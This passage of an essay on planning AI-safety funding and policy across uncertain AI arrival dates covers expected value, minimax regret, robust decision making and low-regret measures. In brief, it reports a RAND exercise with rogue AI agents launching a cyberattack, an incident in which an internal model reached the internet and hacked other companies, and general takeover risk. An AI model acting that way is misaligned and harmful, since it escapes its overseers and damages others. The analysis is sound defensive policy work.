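| Twice as large in Early (an experienced researcher) | 42% | 33% | 25% |
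| Half as large in Early (a funder with mostly new grantees) | 15% | 48% | 37% |

The researcher and the funder agree about when AI will arrive and how good each future would be, but the researcher ranks Early first and the funder ranks it last. So a funder should be careful about copying the priorities of researchers it admires. Researchers should also be careful about copying funders, though a researcher's choice also depends on personal fit.

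The weights differ again for people who want to improve the future beyond preventing takeover. Their work is useful only if there is no takeover, and MacAskill and Taylor think takeover is less likely when AI arrives later. Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 60 per cent in Early, 75 per cent in Middle and 85 per cent in Late (invented figures). If the work would improve the future equally in each, the planning weights become 20, 30 and 50 per cent.

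MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend that such people focus on dates around 2045, but see arguments on both sides. Longer timelines give more time to find good ideas, but today's AI safety researchers would probably have less influence over who adopts them. Takeover might also be less likely in an early scenario than it seems. Current models learn a good deal about human values from human writing, which may make them easier to train safely than whatever replaces them.

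Ord takes a position between these recommendations. In his interview with Wiblin, he grants that work for short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, and that it addresses the period when society is least prepared. But he rejects the advice that everyone should do only that work. A field can follow this view if the people with the most leverage in Early specialise in it while others prepare for later dates.

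### When planning for favourable worlds becomes wishful thinking

Leverage weighting means concentrating on futures where people can make a difference. This is reasonable because the same improvement in the odds of success does by far the most good when success and failure were about equally likely. Suppose a project doubles the odds of avoiding catastrophe. If the chance was 50 per cent, it rises to about 67 per cent. If it was 1 per cent, it rises to just under 2 per cent, and if it was 99 per cent, to about 99.5 per cent.

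Giving these scenarios more weight can lead people to overestimate how likely they are. For example, a member of the invented funder's staff might propose a training programme that will succeed only if transformative AI arrives after 2035, the leading company cooperates, and a new safety technique works. She gives each condition a 40 per cent chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold. At each step she reasons that the funder can't achieve anything if the condition fails, so it may as well assume that it holds. She ends up planning for a scenario with a probability of only 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4 per cent, or about one in sixteen.

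That could still be the right plan, but only if its leverage is high enough. If the programme achieves 100 units of good in those futures and nothing elsewhere, its expected value is 6.4 units. An emergency fund that achieves 10 units in every future would be better. The staff member went wrong by ignoring the probabilities once she had decided which futures to care about. She may also have been wrong that nothing could help in the other 93.6 per cent.

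Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warned against assuming away unpleasant facts in April 2022, when he thought humanity very unlikely to survive advanced AI. He argued that people who do this once tend to do it again with each new piece of bad news, without keeping count, and are soon planning for a world nothing like the real one. He thought that someone could safely make at most one such assumption. He also distrusted the individual probability estimates, arguing that in a field as unfamiliar as AI safety, a plan that appears to have a 40 per cent chance of working will usually fail for reasons nobody foresaw.

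Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, defended a limited version of the approach. The phrase "play to your outs" comes from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is losing badly looks for the few draws that would still allow a win, called "outs", and plays as though one of them will come, because cutting losses would only delay defeat. Ladish agreed with Yudkowsky that people should face the true odds and thought their strategies were identical, but found it more motivating to think about winning than about dying well.

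Ladish distinguished convenient assumptions from conditions that any successful plan would need. If avoiding extinction requires several things to go right, someone can sensibly work on one of them even if the others will probably fail. The funder can therefore check whether each of its staff member's three conditions is one that any successful plan would need. Some cooperation from AI companies may be necessary for almost any technical safety plan to work, so it is reasonable to plan for futures where it happens. The training programme also needs AI to arrive after 2035, but humanity's survival may not depend on that, because other projects could help if AI came earlier.

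The card game is an imperfect guide because a player knows what is in the deck. Ladish accepts this and says people may have to spend most of their time looking for outs before they can play to any. People can also be too pessimistic. A player who wrongly thinks the game is nearly lost will gamble on a rare card when ordinary good play would have won. Similarly, a funder who wrongly believes that only a desperate measure could help in Early will neglect ordinary security work that might have been enough.

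A plan built for one scenario can also do harm in the others, and anyone estimating the plan's value has to subtract that harm. For example, critics accuse AI companies of using the prospect of early AI to justify building powerful systems quickly, on the grounds that careful people should get there first. If AI would otherwise have arrived late, racing to build it may make it arrive sooner and remove the extra time to prepare.

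People can also give an unlikely scenario too little weight. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that if someone rightly gives AI a 1 per cent chance of arriving soon, then in most of the other 99 per cent of cases the chance will look close to zero in hindsight. Few people want to spend twenty years on work that will probably look like a waste of time. He thought that this fear of looking foolish outweighed people's attraction to near and concrete problems, and would leave early scenarios with too little work. But he also worried that if a large and confident campaign about early AI proved wrong, the public might stop listening to warnings about a later date.

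## Testing strategies without agreed probabilities

Most of the calculations so far need a probability for each scenario. But suppose the invented funder's board has one member who trusts A, one who trusts B and one who trusts C, and none will accept the pooled weights of 25, 30 and 45 per cent. The board then faces deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the right model. It can still estimate how each plan would turn out in each scenario and choose by a rule that uses only those estimates.

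### Rules that use only the results

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) set out the main rules in one notation. A decision-maker chooses an action *c* from a set *C*, and the true state of the world, *s*, could be any state in a set *S*. The result is worth *w*(*c*, *s*).

Action *d* weakly dominates action *c* if *w*(*d*, *s*) is at least as large as *w*(*c*, *s*) in every state and larger in at least one. Almost all researchers agree that a decision-maker should discard dominated actions. This usually leaves several actions, and Dominitz and Manski think there are reasonable ways to choose among them but no single best way.

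The maximin rule picks the action with the best worst-case result:

max over *c* of [ min over *s* of *w*(*c*, *s*) ].

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage criticised maximin as too pessimistic and proposed minimax regret instead. In the same notation, the rule of keeping the largest regret as small as possible is

min over *c* of [ max over *s* of ( max over *d* of *w*(*d*, *s*) − *w*(*c*, *s*) ) ].

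Suppose one plan achieves 5 units of good in each of three scenarios, while another achieves 100, 100 and 4. A planner using maximin picks the first because its worst result is 1 unit better. A planner using minimax regret picks the second because it is never more than 1 unit worse than the first, while the first can be 95 units worse than the second.

The invented funder's staff have drawn up three plans for the $100 million and estimated the payoff of each. These payoffs, also invented, already include leverage, so averaging them requires only plain probabilities as weights.

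| Invented plan | Early | Middle | Late | Worst result | Largest regret | Expected good at 25/30/45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on early | 10 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 4.15 |
| Bet on late | 1 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 6.25 |
| Split | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.80 |

None of the three plans dominates another. The best available results are 10 units in Early, 6 in Middle and 10 in Late, so the split has regrets of 3, 0 and 5. Each bet has a regret of 9 if the opposite scenario happens. The split is therefore the best plan under both maximin and minimax regret. Under the pooled weights, the bet on late is best, and the funder can expect to achieve 0.45 units (about 7 per cent) less with the split. The split's maximum regret is 5 units, compared with 9 for the bet on late.

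### Where the choice switches

The board may not need to agree on exact probabilities. Let *p* be the chance of Early, and divide the remaining probability between Middle and Late in the ratio 2 to 3, as in the pooled forecast. If Early doesn't happen, the bet on late achieves 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 8 units on average. Its expected result is therefore *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 8, or 8 − 7*p*. The same steps give

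bet on early: 2.2 + 7.8*p*

split: 5.4 + 1.6*p*.

The funder should bet on late if *p* is below about 30 per cent, split if it is between about 30 and 52 per cent, and bet on early if it is above about 52 per cent. At each threshold, the strategies on either side are equally good.

A board member who gives Early 10 per cent and one who gives it 28 per cent therefore don't need to agree, because they would choose the same plan. But the pooled 25 per cent is only five points below the first switching point. Giving A 60 per cent of the weight, which changed the pooled forecast to 35, 30 and 35 per cent, makes the split best, with an expected value of 6 units against 5.35 for the bet on late and 5.05 for the bet on early. So the board needs to settle how much it trusts A, but only precisely enough to choose between splitting and betting on late.

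### Regret across forecasters

The board can also apply minimax regret across forecasters instead of scenarios. Each forecaster's probabilities imply an expected result for every plan. A plan's regret under a forecaster is how far its expected result falls short of the best plan's under the same probabilities.

| Invented plan | Expected good under A | Under B | Under C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
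| Bet on early | 6.40 | 3.85 | 2.20 | 6.10 |
| Bet on late | 4.00 | 6.45 | 8.30 | 2.40 |
| Split | 6.30 | 5.75 | 5.35 | 2.95 |

The rule now picks the bet on late. Even A gives Early only a 50 per cent chance, so under A's forecast the funder's expected loss from betting on late is 2.4 units. That is less than the 2.95 units it would expect to lose under C's forecast if it split. This version of the rule is better for a funder that finds all three forecasters credible, because it uses their probabilities.

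The answer still depends on which forecasters the board consults. Suppose it adds a hypothetical forecaster, E, who gives the three scenarios probabilities of 80, 15 and 5 per cent. Betting on late would then fall 6.6 units short of the best strategy by E's forecast, and minimax regret would switch to the split. An ordinary average would give E a quarter of the weight, whereas minimax regret assigns no fixed weights and judges each strategy by the forecast under which it falls furthest short.

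### How an option that nobody chooses can change the answer

A staff member now proposes a crash programme that would achieve 17 units in Early and none in Middle or Late. The other plans do not change.

| Invented plan | Early | Middle | Late | Largest regret before | Largest regret after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on early | 10 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Bet on late | 1 | 5 | 10 | 9 | 16 |
| Split | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
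| Crash programme | 17 | 0 | 0 | – | 10 |

The crash programme raises the best result in Early from 10 units to 17, so every other plan has 7 more units of regret there. The split's largest regret rises to 10. The bet on early now has 7 units of regret in Early, but its largest regret is still 9, in Late. The minimax regret choice therefore changes from the split to the bet on early, even though the funder doesn't choose the crash programme and the split would do as much good as before.

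This property, known as menu dependence, arises because the formula compares each action with the best one in *C*. Maximin and expected value don't have it, because they score each plan by its own results. Under the pooled weights, the crash programme is worth 4.25 units, and the bet on late remains best at 6.25.

A supporter of the rule could answer that the crash programme does change what the funder stands to lose, because the board will know in 2030 that it could have achieved 17 units. That may matter to an organisation that has to justify its decisions to donors, but it shouldn't matter to one that cares only about how much good it does.

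Menu dependence also makes the rule easy to manipulate. Anyone who wants the board to bet on early can propose an ambitious programme and estimate its payoff generously. In this example, any payoff in Early between 16 and 20 units switches the choice to betting on early, and a payoff above 20 leads to the crash programme itself. The board should include only plans it could carry out, and check whether its choice stays the same when it removes the doubtful ones.

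### Which scenarios to include

The list of scenarios can matter just as much. Suppose the staff add a fourth scenario, Sudden, in which a single company's AI leaps ahead within months and early preparation is extremely valuable. The bet on early would achieve 30 units, the split 12 and the bet on late nothing. Regret in Sudden is therefore 18 units for the split and 30 for the bet on late, so minimax regret now picks the bet on early. If Sudden has a one-in-a-thousand chance, adding it changes the expected values by only about 0.03 units, but it still determines which option minimax regret picks.

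Leaving out a scenario amounts to giving it a probability of zero, so the obvious remedy of leaving out scenarios that are too unlikely brings probabilities back in. If C persuades the board to leave out Early, the bet on late has a largest regret of only 1 unit and wins easily. If the board leaves out Late instead, the bet on early wins.

Dominitz and Manski accept that the chosen action can vary markedly with the list of states. They warn that a planner who lists too few states assumes knowledge that nobody has, and may wrongly discard an action as dominated. In the invented example, removing Early from the list makes the bet on early look worse than both other plans. If the list is too long, the planner ignores credible information and may keep actions that realistic assumptions would rule out. Dominitz and Manski want planners to try weak assumptions and then stronger ones, and see how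 the conclusions change. They don't claim that this will produce a single correct list.

Other analysts minimise average regret across the scenarios instead of the largest regret, which makes extreme scenarios less important. This is the same as picking the action with the highest average result, as if all scenarios were equally likely. An action's average regret equals the average of the best available results in each scenario minus the action's own average result, and the first number is the same for every action.

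With three scenarios, the split has the highest average payoff, 6 units. But the staff could divide Late into the 2040s and everything after, with the same payoffs in each part. The bet on late would then have the highest average, 6.5 units against 5.75 for the split. Minimax regret gives the same result either way, because repeating a scenario doesn't change any strategy's largest regret.

A more basic objection is that minimax regret reflects an extreme aversion to unknown probabilities, so a planner who follows it will give up a large and fairly likely gain to avoid a remote loss. Its defenders can reply that precise probabilities are sometimes too arbitrary to stake a large budget on. Two careful analysts with the same evidence may make slightly different but equally defensible assumptions and recommend opposite plans.

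That reply is somewhat persuasive for questions such as how governments will react to AI, but less so for arrival dates, where the board has three credible forecasts. The board would do better to use minimax regret as a check on the expected-value calculation. When the two methods give different answers, as they do here, the staff can identify which scenario causes the regret and consider whether they believe its payoffs.

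### Robust decision making, step by step

Robust decision making (RDM) makes that search systematic. Researchers at RAND developed the method for problems where nobody trusts any single forecast. RAND's Robert Lempert writes in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025) that it aims to improve decisions rather than predictions. Analysts usually try to agree on assumptions before working out the best action, but in RDM they start with possible strategies and look for the futures in which each one fails.

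The invented funder can try this on a small scale. The steps are as follows.

1. Frame the decision. The staff list their goals, the possible strategies, the uncertainties and a model that connects them. Their first strategy is to found a security institute at the start of 2027. It succeeds if it opens before transformative AI arrives and the AI companies let its staff in.
2. Simulate many futures. The staff try six arrival dates (2028, 2030, 2032, 2034, 2040 and 2050), three opening dates (the end of 2029, 2031 or 2033), and companies that either cooperate or refuse. This makes 6 × 3 × 2 = 36 futures.
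3. Find the conditions under which the strategy fails. The institute fails in 24 of the 36 futures. In 18 of them the companies refuse to cooperate, and in the other 6 they cooperate but the institute opens too late.
4. Revise the strategy. The staff now propose a team inside an existing organisation, which would be ready by the end of 2029 and could work with government laboratories if the companies refused. It fails only when AI arrives in 2028, which is 6 of the 36 futures.
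5. Compare the trade-offs. The institute would achieve 10 units of good if it succeeded, and the team only 6. Even if the institute always opened in time, it would be the better choice only if the companies were more than 60 per cent likely to cooperate.

The institute's main weakness is that it needs the companies' permission, though the board had been arguing about arrival dates. Members can all accept the team, whether they trust A, B or C, if they agree that cooperation is less than 60 per cent likely. They would then start again with new strategies or a wider range of futures. Many RDM plans also specify in advance the signs that would make the planner change strategy.

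Real RDM studies use computer models to simulate thousands of futures, and statistical algorithms to find the few conditions that best separate the futures where a strategy fails from those where it succeeds. Running a model many times to learn what follows from different assumptions, instead of once to predict what will happen, is called exploratory modelling.

Lempert illustrates RDM with a choice between carbon taxes and subsidies for clean technology. In the original study, analysts varied 30 uncertain inputs and produced 1,611 futures, all consistent with economic and energy data from 1950 to 2000. They compared doing nothing, taxes alone, subsidies alone, and both together. Taxes alone worked best where new technologies spread easily and climate change did little damage.

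The combination worked best in most other cases, and lost relatively little where taxes alone were better. The analysts then used a search algorithm to look for plausible futures that would overturn this conclusion, and found none. They showed which beliefs about technology and climate damage would favour each policy, without asking anyone to agree on how likely each future was.

RDM can still rely on hidden probabilities when it ranks strategies by the number of futures in which they succeed. The invented team succeeds in 30 futures out of 36 and the institute in 12, but this is impressive only to someone who thinks the futures are about equally likely. The staff could change the count just by testing more arrival dates before 2030. However, the finding that the institute always fails without cooperation holds however many futures the staff test, provided the model is right about what the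 institute needs.

### A climate study with 100 models

In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) used minimax regret to compare policies for cutting carbon emissions. Economists study such policies with models that link the economy to the climate, but they disagree about how to build these models. The researchers built 100 model structures from every combination of five projections of population and economic growth, two climate models, two models of the cost of cutting emissions, and five estimates of the damage from warming.

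For each structure, they calculated the emissions path that would be best if that structure were correct. They then tested all 100 paths in all 100 structures and ranked the paths by their largest regret. They used probabilities for uncertain numbers within each structure, but not for which structure was right.

The path with the lowest maximum regret cuts net emissions to zero by 2050. About 80 per cent of the candidate paths take longer, and 30 per cent take until after 2100. Under the selected path, expected warming peaks at 2.2°C on average across the structures, and at 2.6°C in the worst one. Across all 10,000 combinations, the average peak is 2.6°C and the highest is 5°C.

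The rule favours fast cuts because emitting too much carbon causes far more regret than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much caused about four times as much regret on average as emitting too little by the same amount, and the largest regret was about fifteen times as high. Most of the difference came from structures in which warming permanently slows economic growth, and from disagreement about future population, growth and emissions.

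For comparison, Rennels and colleagues gave all 100 structures equal probability and calculated the path with the highest average result. That path reaches zero almost thirty years later. They conclude that avoiding regret requires much faster cuts than averaging the models does.

One of their results complicates this conclusion. They also picked the candidate path with the lowest average regret, and it too reaches zero in 2050. Under their formula, this path is also the candidate with the highest average result, so it should resemble the equal-probability path, but the two reach zero almost thirty years apart.

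One likely reason is that the researchers applied the regret rules only to the 100 candidates and calculated the equal-probability path separately, without adding it to the list. At least some of the thirty-year gap may therefore come from the limited list of candidates rather than from avoiding regret.

The study also shows how much judgement goes into choosing the extremes. In one damage model, the coldest countries gain so much from warming that their economies eventually grow to thousands of times their normal size. The researchers limited such gains to 500 per cent. This limit is sensible, but it could affect which policy ranks best under a worst-case rule. They also had few models of the cost of cutting emissions and say that this uncertainty needs better treatment. If cuts could cost far more than in those models, the regret from cutting too fast would be larger.

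The study also does not complete every step of RDM. It identifies what causes regret but does not use this to design a better policy, and its policies never change as people learn more. Its comparison of opposite mistakes is the most useful lesson for the invented funder. In the funder's payoff table, the two bets have the same largest regret, 9 units. The case for spending more on Early would be much stronger if preparing too late were four times as bad as preparing too early, as with emissions, but nobody has measured whether it is.

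### What researchers have done on AI

Nobody appears to have published a full quantitative RDM study of AI policy, with many simulated futures, a search for the conditions under which strategies fail, and revisions to those strategies. RAND's closest work consists of exercises in which participants play senior American officials, discuss a crisis, and recommend a response to the president.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for support.

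The participants' advice depended on how much time they thought was left to act, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

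A companion report, *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, in which rogue AI agents launch a cyberattack across the world. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system, so they gave priority to finding out quickly who was responsible. Many thought current capabilities would not be enough to respond to such an attack, and that the government would need to prepare a detailed plan beforehand.

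These exercises can show which beliefs change a decision, much as the third step of RDM does. In Two Moonshots, for example, an argument about policy was partly about the definition of AGI. But each exercise follows a single storyline, so ten discussions cannot show how often a policy would fail if the attack came from someone else, or if China's programme took five years instead of one.

Some researchers have suggested using simulation for this. *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, an online post based on a 2022 talk, introduced policy researchers to methods for finding strategies that hold up in especially vulnerable scenarios. A reader commenting on another post, *Rebooting AI governance*, asked how such methods differ from MTAIR, a project that maps competing hypotheses about AI risk. MTAIR planned eventually to turn its map into a model that could estimate, among other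 things, the probability that transformative AI arrives by a given date. That estimate would give the invented board a fourth forecast to weigh. But the board could also run the model with many different inputs and see which plans failed, which would be closer to RDM.

A proposal posted online in 2026 goes further and calls for a shared computer model that AI policy organisations could adapt to test their own strategies. Its author had not seen anyone use exploratory modelling in AI governance. The proposal uses Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, to show why a handful of written scenarios isn't enough. China might block Taiwan's chip exports, block the supplies its factories need, or invade.

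The factories might then be destroyed by their owners, defended, captured intact, or left idle because staff stay at home. That makes twelve combinations, not counting the ways the American or Dutch government might respond. The model would generate tens of thousands of futures, but it was still only a proposal and had no results.

It would also be harder to check than a climate model. The analysts who compared carbon taxes with subsidies could discard any future that didn't fit fifty years of data. No comparable record exists for AI that changes civilisation, so thousands of simulated futures might all share one wrong assumption about how companies or governments behave. A related danger, according to the proposal, is that organisations that now make different mistakes might start making the same ones if they all tested their plans on one model.

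## Choosing measures that pay off whichever forecast is right

All members of the invented board could accept the small security team because it would be useful in almost every future the staff tested. Many AI policy proposals appeal for the same reason. Their supporters call them "no-regret" or "low-regret", often using the two terms interchangeably.

A no-regret measure is worth taking in every scenario. A low-regret measure may prove unnecessary in some scenarios, but it wastes few resources when it does. Fixing security flaws in hospital software is close to no-regret, since criminals already attack hospitals. Rehearsing for an attack by rogue AI agents is low-regret, because the hospital loses only a few days of staff time if no such attack comes.

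Both labels are looser than the minimax rule's definition of regret, since a measure can be worth its cost in every scenario and still do much less good than another use of the same money.

### A test for low-regret measures

A planner can test a measure with four questions:

- What does it cost if transformative AI arrives late or never?
- What does it save if transformative AI arrives early, and would it be ready in time?
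- Can the people who adopt it reverse it later?
- Does it harm anyone's plan in another scenario?

Fist, Khan and colleagues apply a similar standard to American policy in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They want each measure to target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and to slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It should cost little or bring clear benefits even if AI never automates its own research. It should not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulatory system that is easy to misuse. The criteria don't cover how long a measure takes to work, which matters a great deal if transformative AI could arrive by 2029.

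Others propose such measures for different reasons. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, compare six archetypal strategies for RAND and recommend several no-regret steps as the first foundations of a full strategy. They expect AI to change the balance of power between countries, though perhaps more slowly than enthusiasts claim. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare to regulate well, because competent institutions take time to build and officials who wait until the risks are obvious will probably be too late.

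Sometimes the answers about cost and savings are enough to calculate a break-even point. Suppose a measure costs *c* and helps only in Early, which has probability *p*. It is worth paying for if it saves more than *c* / *p* on average when Early happens.

Fist and colleagues want the CDC, the American public health agency, to spend $80 million a year on an early-warning system that looks for new pathogens in samples from travellers, wastewater and clinics. Running it from 2027 to 2029 would cost $240 million. Someone who believes forecaster A should support it if it would save an average of at least $480 million in Early. The threshold is $1.2 billion for B and $4.8 billion for C. A 1 per cent chance of preventing $480 billion of damage, which a severe pandemic could easily cause, would meet even C's threshold. A and C could therefore both support the system despite their different forecasts.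 The calculation also leaves out natural outbreaks, which the system could detect in any scenario.

### Applying the test

| Measure | Cost if AI arrives late | What it could do if AI arrives early | Can governments reverse it? | Possible harm to other plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff in government | Salaries | Allow a faster and better-informed response | Yes | Officials may regulate too readily |
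| Incident reporting | Some paperwork | Warn of dangers sooner | Yes, by changing the law | Trade secrets may leak |
| Independent evaluation | Fees and staff time | Find dangerous abilities before release | Yes | Outside access creates security risks |
| Security of model weights | Low for basic standards, high for special buildings | Stop thieves from copying a dangerous model | Partly, since buildings are a sunk cost | Secrecy may keep evaluators out |
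| Protection for whistleblowers | Some frivolous lawsuits | Reveal dangers that a company hides | Yes, by changing the law | Staff may take trade secrets |
| Defences against pandemics | Little waste, since natural outbreaks continue | Limit an attack that AI helped to plan | Mostly | Checks may delay legitimate research |
| Defences against cyberattack | Little waste, since criminals attack anyway | Limit attacks by AI agents | Mostly | Tools that find flaws can help attackers |

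The last two come closest to being no-regret, because pandemics and cyberattacks are dangerous even without advanced AI. Fist and colleagues acknowledge that AI's measured help to novices trying to make biological weapons was not significant as of mid-2025, and that experts disagree about whether this will change. They would still start now, because defences depend on factories and stockpiles that take longer to build than an attack takes to prepare. One of their cybersecurity proposals is to use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of critical open-source code into the programming language Rust, which would make the software safer even if AI progressed no further, because Rust prevents many common errors.

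Reporting, evaluation and whistleblower protection mainly provide information, and they can take very little effort. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration but never adopted would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months.

Existing laws leave gaps in disclosure and whistleblower protection. California and New York both require leading AI companies to publish safety policies, but according to Fist and colleagues, neither state's law would have made OpenAI disclose a recent incident in which one of its internal models reached the open internet and hacked other companies. California's special protections for AI whistleblowers cover only employees whose work involves managing catastrophic risks. A bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect people who report a substantial and specific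 danger to the public. Winter and Bullock consider this protection necessary because a model may be dangerous even if no law has been broken.

Whether security for model weights is low-regret depends on its scale. Weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and someone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Fist and colleagues cite a RAND estimate that a small, highly secure data centre would cost $37–50 million as a proof of concept, and a full commercial-scale version $277–345 million. A government could build the small one without much regret. The larger one is harder to justify to someone who believes C, and the government can decide whether to build it after learning from the small one.

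Whether a measure is affordable also depends on who pays. The same recommendations include a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's main body for testing AI. That is a tiny part of federal spending, but it would use up the invented funder's $100 million in about 14 months. The funder might do better to train people CAISI could later hire.

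### Resilience and the ability to respond

Many of these measures aim at resilience, the ability to withstand a shock and recover from it. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience helps countries compete. He draws on Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems because nobody can foresee every way that failures will interact. Jackson expects AI agents to make such accidents more common. He therefore expects a country's long-term success to depend on how much it gains from AI after subtracting the harm from accidents and misuse.

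A country that adopts advanced AI later could therefore overtake one that adopts it earlier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one country gains 10 units of benefit a year but loses 6 to accidents and misuse. A second country starts three years later and gains the same 10 units a year, but loses only 3 because it prepared. Seven years after the first country started, both have a total net gain of 28 units, and from then on the second is ahead.

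Jackson focuses mainly on futures between extreme abundance and human extinction. Within that range, resilience is useful whether advanced AI arrives in 2029 or 2045. Resilience would help the second country much less if the first could use its three-year lead to dominate everyone else permanently.

Resilience also requires organisations to work together when prevention fails. Mengesha (2026) finds in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and give little attention to a joint response. He points out that even 99 per cent reliability would not guarantee safety. For example, if safeguards have a 99 per cent chance of stopping each of 100 independent threats, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

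His remedy is a public registry of possible crises. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The registry's staff would look for gaps and incompatible plans. Companies with good plans might get easier access to government contracts, and those that failed to act as promised could forfeit a bond.

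Mengesha also explains that sensible preparations often don't happen because the benefits are spread across society, while the costs fall on whoever slows down development or pays for spare capacity. A measure can therefore be low-regret for society and still look expensive to the company that has to carry it out.

Reporting rules alone will not close this gap. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI emergencies, points out that the United States has no federal plan for responding when an AI system crosses a dangerous threshold. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends that government, companies and non-profits hold regular exercises together, and that AI companies help update the government's plans for cyber incidents. Both measures would also be useful for ordinary cyberattacks.

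### Measures that depend on the forecast

Pausing development of the most advanced AI could be extremely valuable if A is right and the systems are dangerous. If C is right, a pause now might delay useful products and medical research by years, and researchers would have decades to work on safety even without it. Winter and Bullock add that research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian countries. Fist and colleagues prefer to set danger thresholds now. They would encourage companies to move staff and computing power from the riskiest work to safety and defence only if AI research crossed a threshold.

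Licensing would require companies to prove that an AI system is safe before they develop it. This might stop a dangerous project in the Early scenario, but licensing rules are hard to design in advance and hard to change afterwards. Winter and Bullock illustrate the general problem of rigid rules with SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that never became law. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run for its base model. Updating the limit would have required a new law. Letting a regulator update it would be faster, but would give unelected officials more power.

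A crash national programme is a still larger bet on one date. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, has proposed that the American government take over the development of transformative AI and spend trillions of dollars on it, starting in perhaps 2027 or 2028. If success is decades away, much of that money will go to waste, and other countries may have started rival programmes that are hard to stop. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) warns that an all-out race would endanger American security. It recommends making the country's AI industry more resilient instead, and draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War's nuclear rivalry.

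The test is less conclusive for strict limits on open models, whose weights anyone can download. A government can lift a restriction later, but nobody can recall weights once they are public. So on reversibility alone, the limits look better than allowing release. But Fist and colleagues estimate that Chinese and open-weight models are only about eight months behind the leading American ones, so the limits may achieve little if other countries don't adopt them.

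Limits on open models can also do harm if the forecast behind them is wrong. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that defences against one imagined future can make another worse. Someone who fears an uncontrollable superintelligence may want only a few companies to have powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be a normal technology that spreads gradually, as electricity and the internet did. If they are right, restricting it to a few companies will concentrate economic power and make society depend on a few systems, any of which could fail. They therefore want governments to make resilience their main aim.

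A compromise between the two views can be worse than either side's own policy. A weak licensing system might fail to stop a dangerous superintelligence but still keep small competitors out of the market. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027* is hard to find. A planner can instead look for measures that each side already wants for its own reasons.

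### What the rival camps agree on

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor looked for such measures with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Some members of both camps had met at a workshop that July, where they spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini then brought the group together to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk.

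All of them think that AI companies should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should test models during and after training, and that governments should strengthen whistleblower protections and hire more technical experts. They would treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not let current systems control nuclear weapons or other critical systems on their own. They also want governments to watch for companies secretly using AI to make very rapid progress in AI research.

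Narayanan and Kapoor still disagree with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen about what would keep very advanced AI under control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safeguards outside the model to help even if its training has not made it trustworthy. The other three think those safeguards will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so they consider it extremely important to solve alignment first. The two groups could therefore support the same transparency law but want to divide a research budget very differently.

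The agreement may also have become less stable. In the Asterisk essay, both camps thought that AI able to match top human experts at virtually everything would probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland had median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Lifland's group has since moved its forecasts much earlier, so the two camps probably now disagree more about the next few years. The shared measures could still be worthwhile, but people who expect such rapid progress have more reason to want stronger ones as well.

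Agreement on broader aims can be easier to reach but less useful. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, name two things people need to benefit from AI: an environment in which humans keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and enough international stability to build that environment. Supporters of a pause and of a crash programme could both accept these aims and still disagree about every grant.

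### What the labels can hide

People who call a measure "no-regret" often leave out its opportunity cost, the good that the same money could have done elsewhere. Suppose the invented funder can spend its next $10 million on either an incident-reporting project that does 3 units of good in every scenario or a long-term research grant that does most of its good in the Late scenario.

| Use of the invented funder's next $10 million | Early | Middle | Late | Expected good under A | Under B | Under C |
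|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident-reporting project | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
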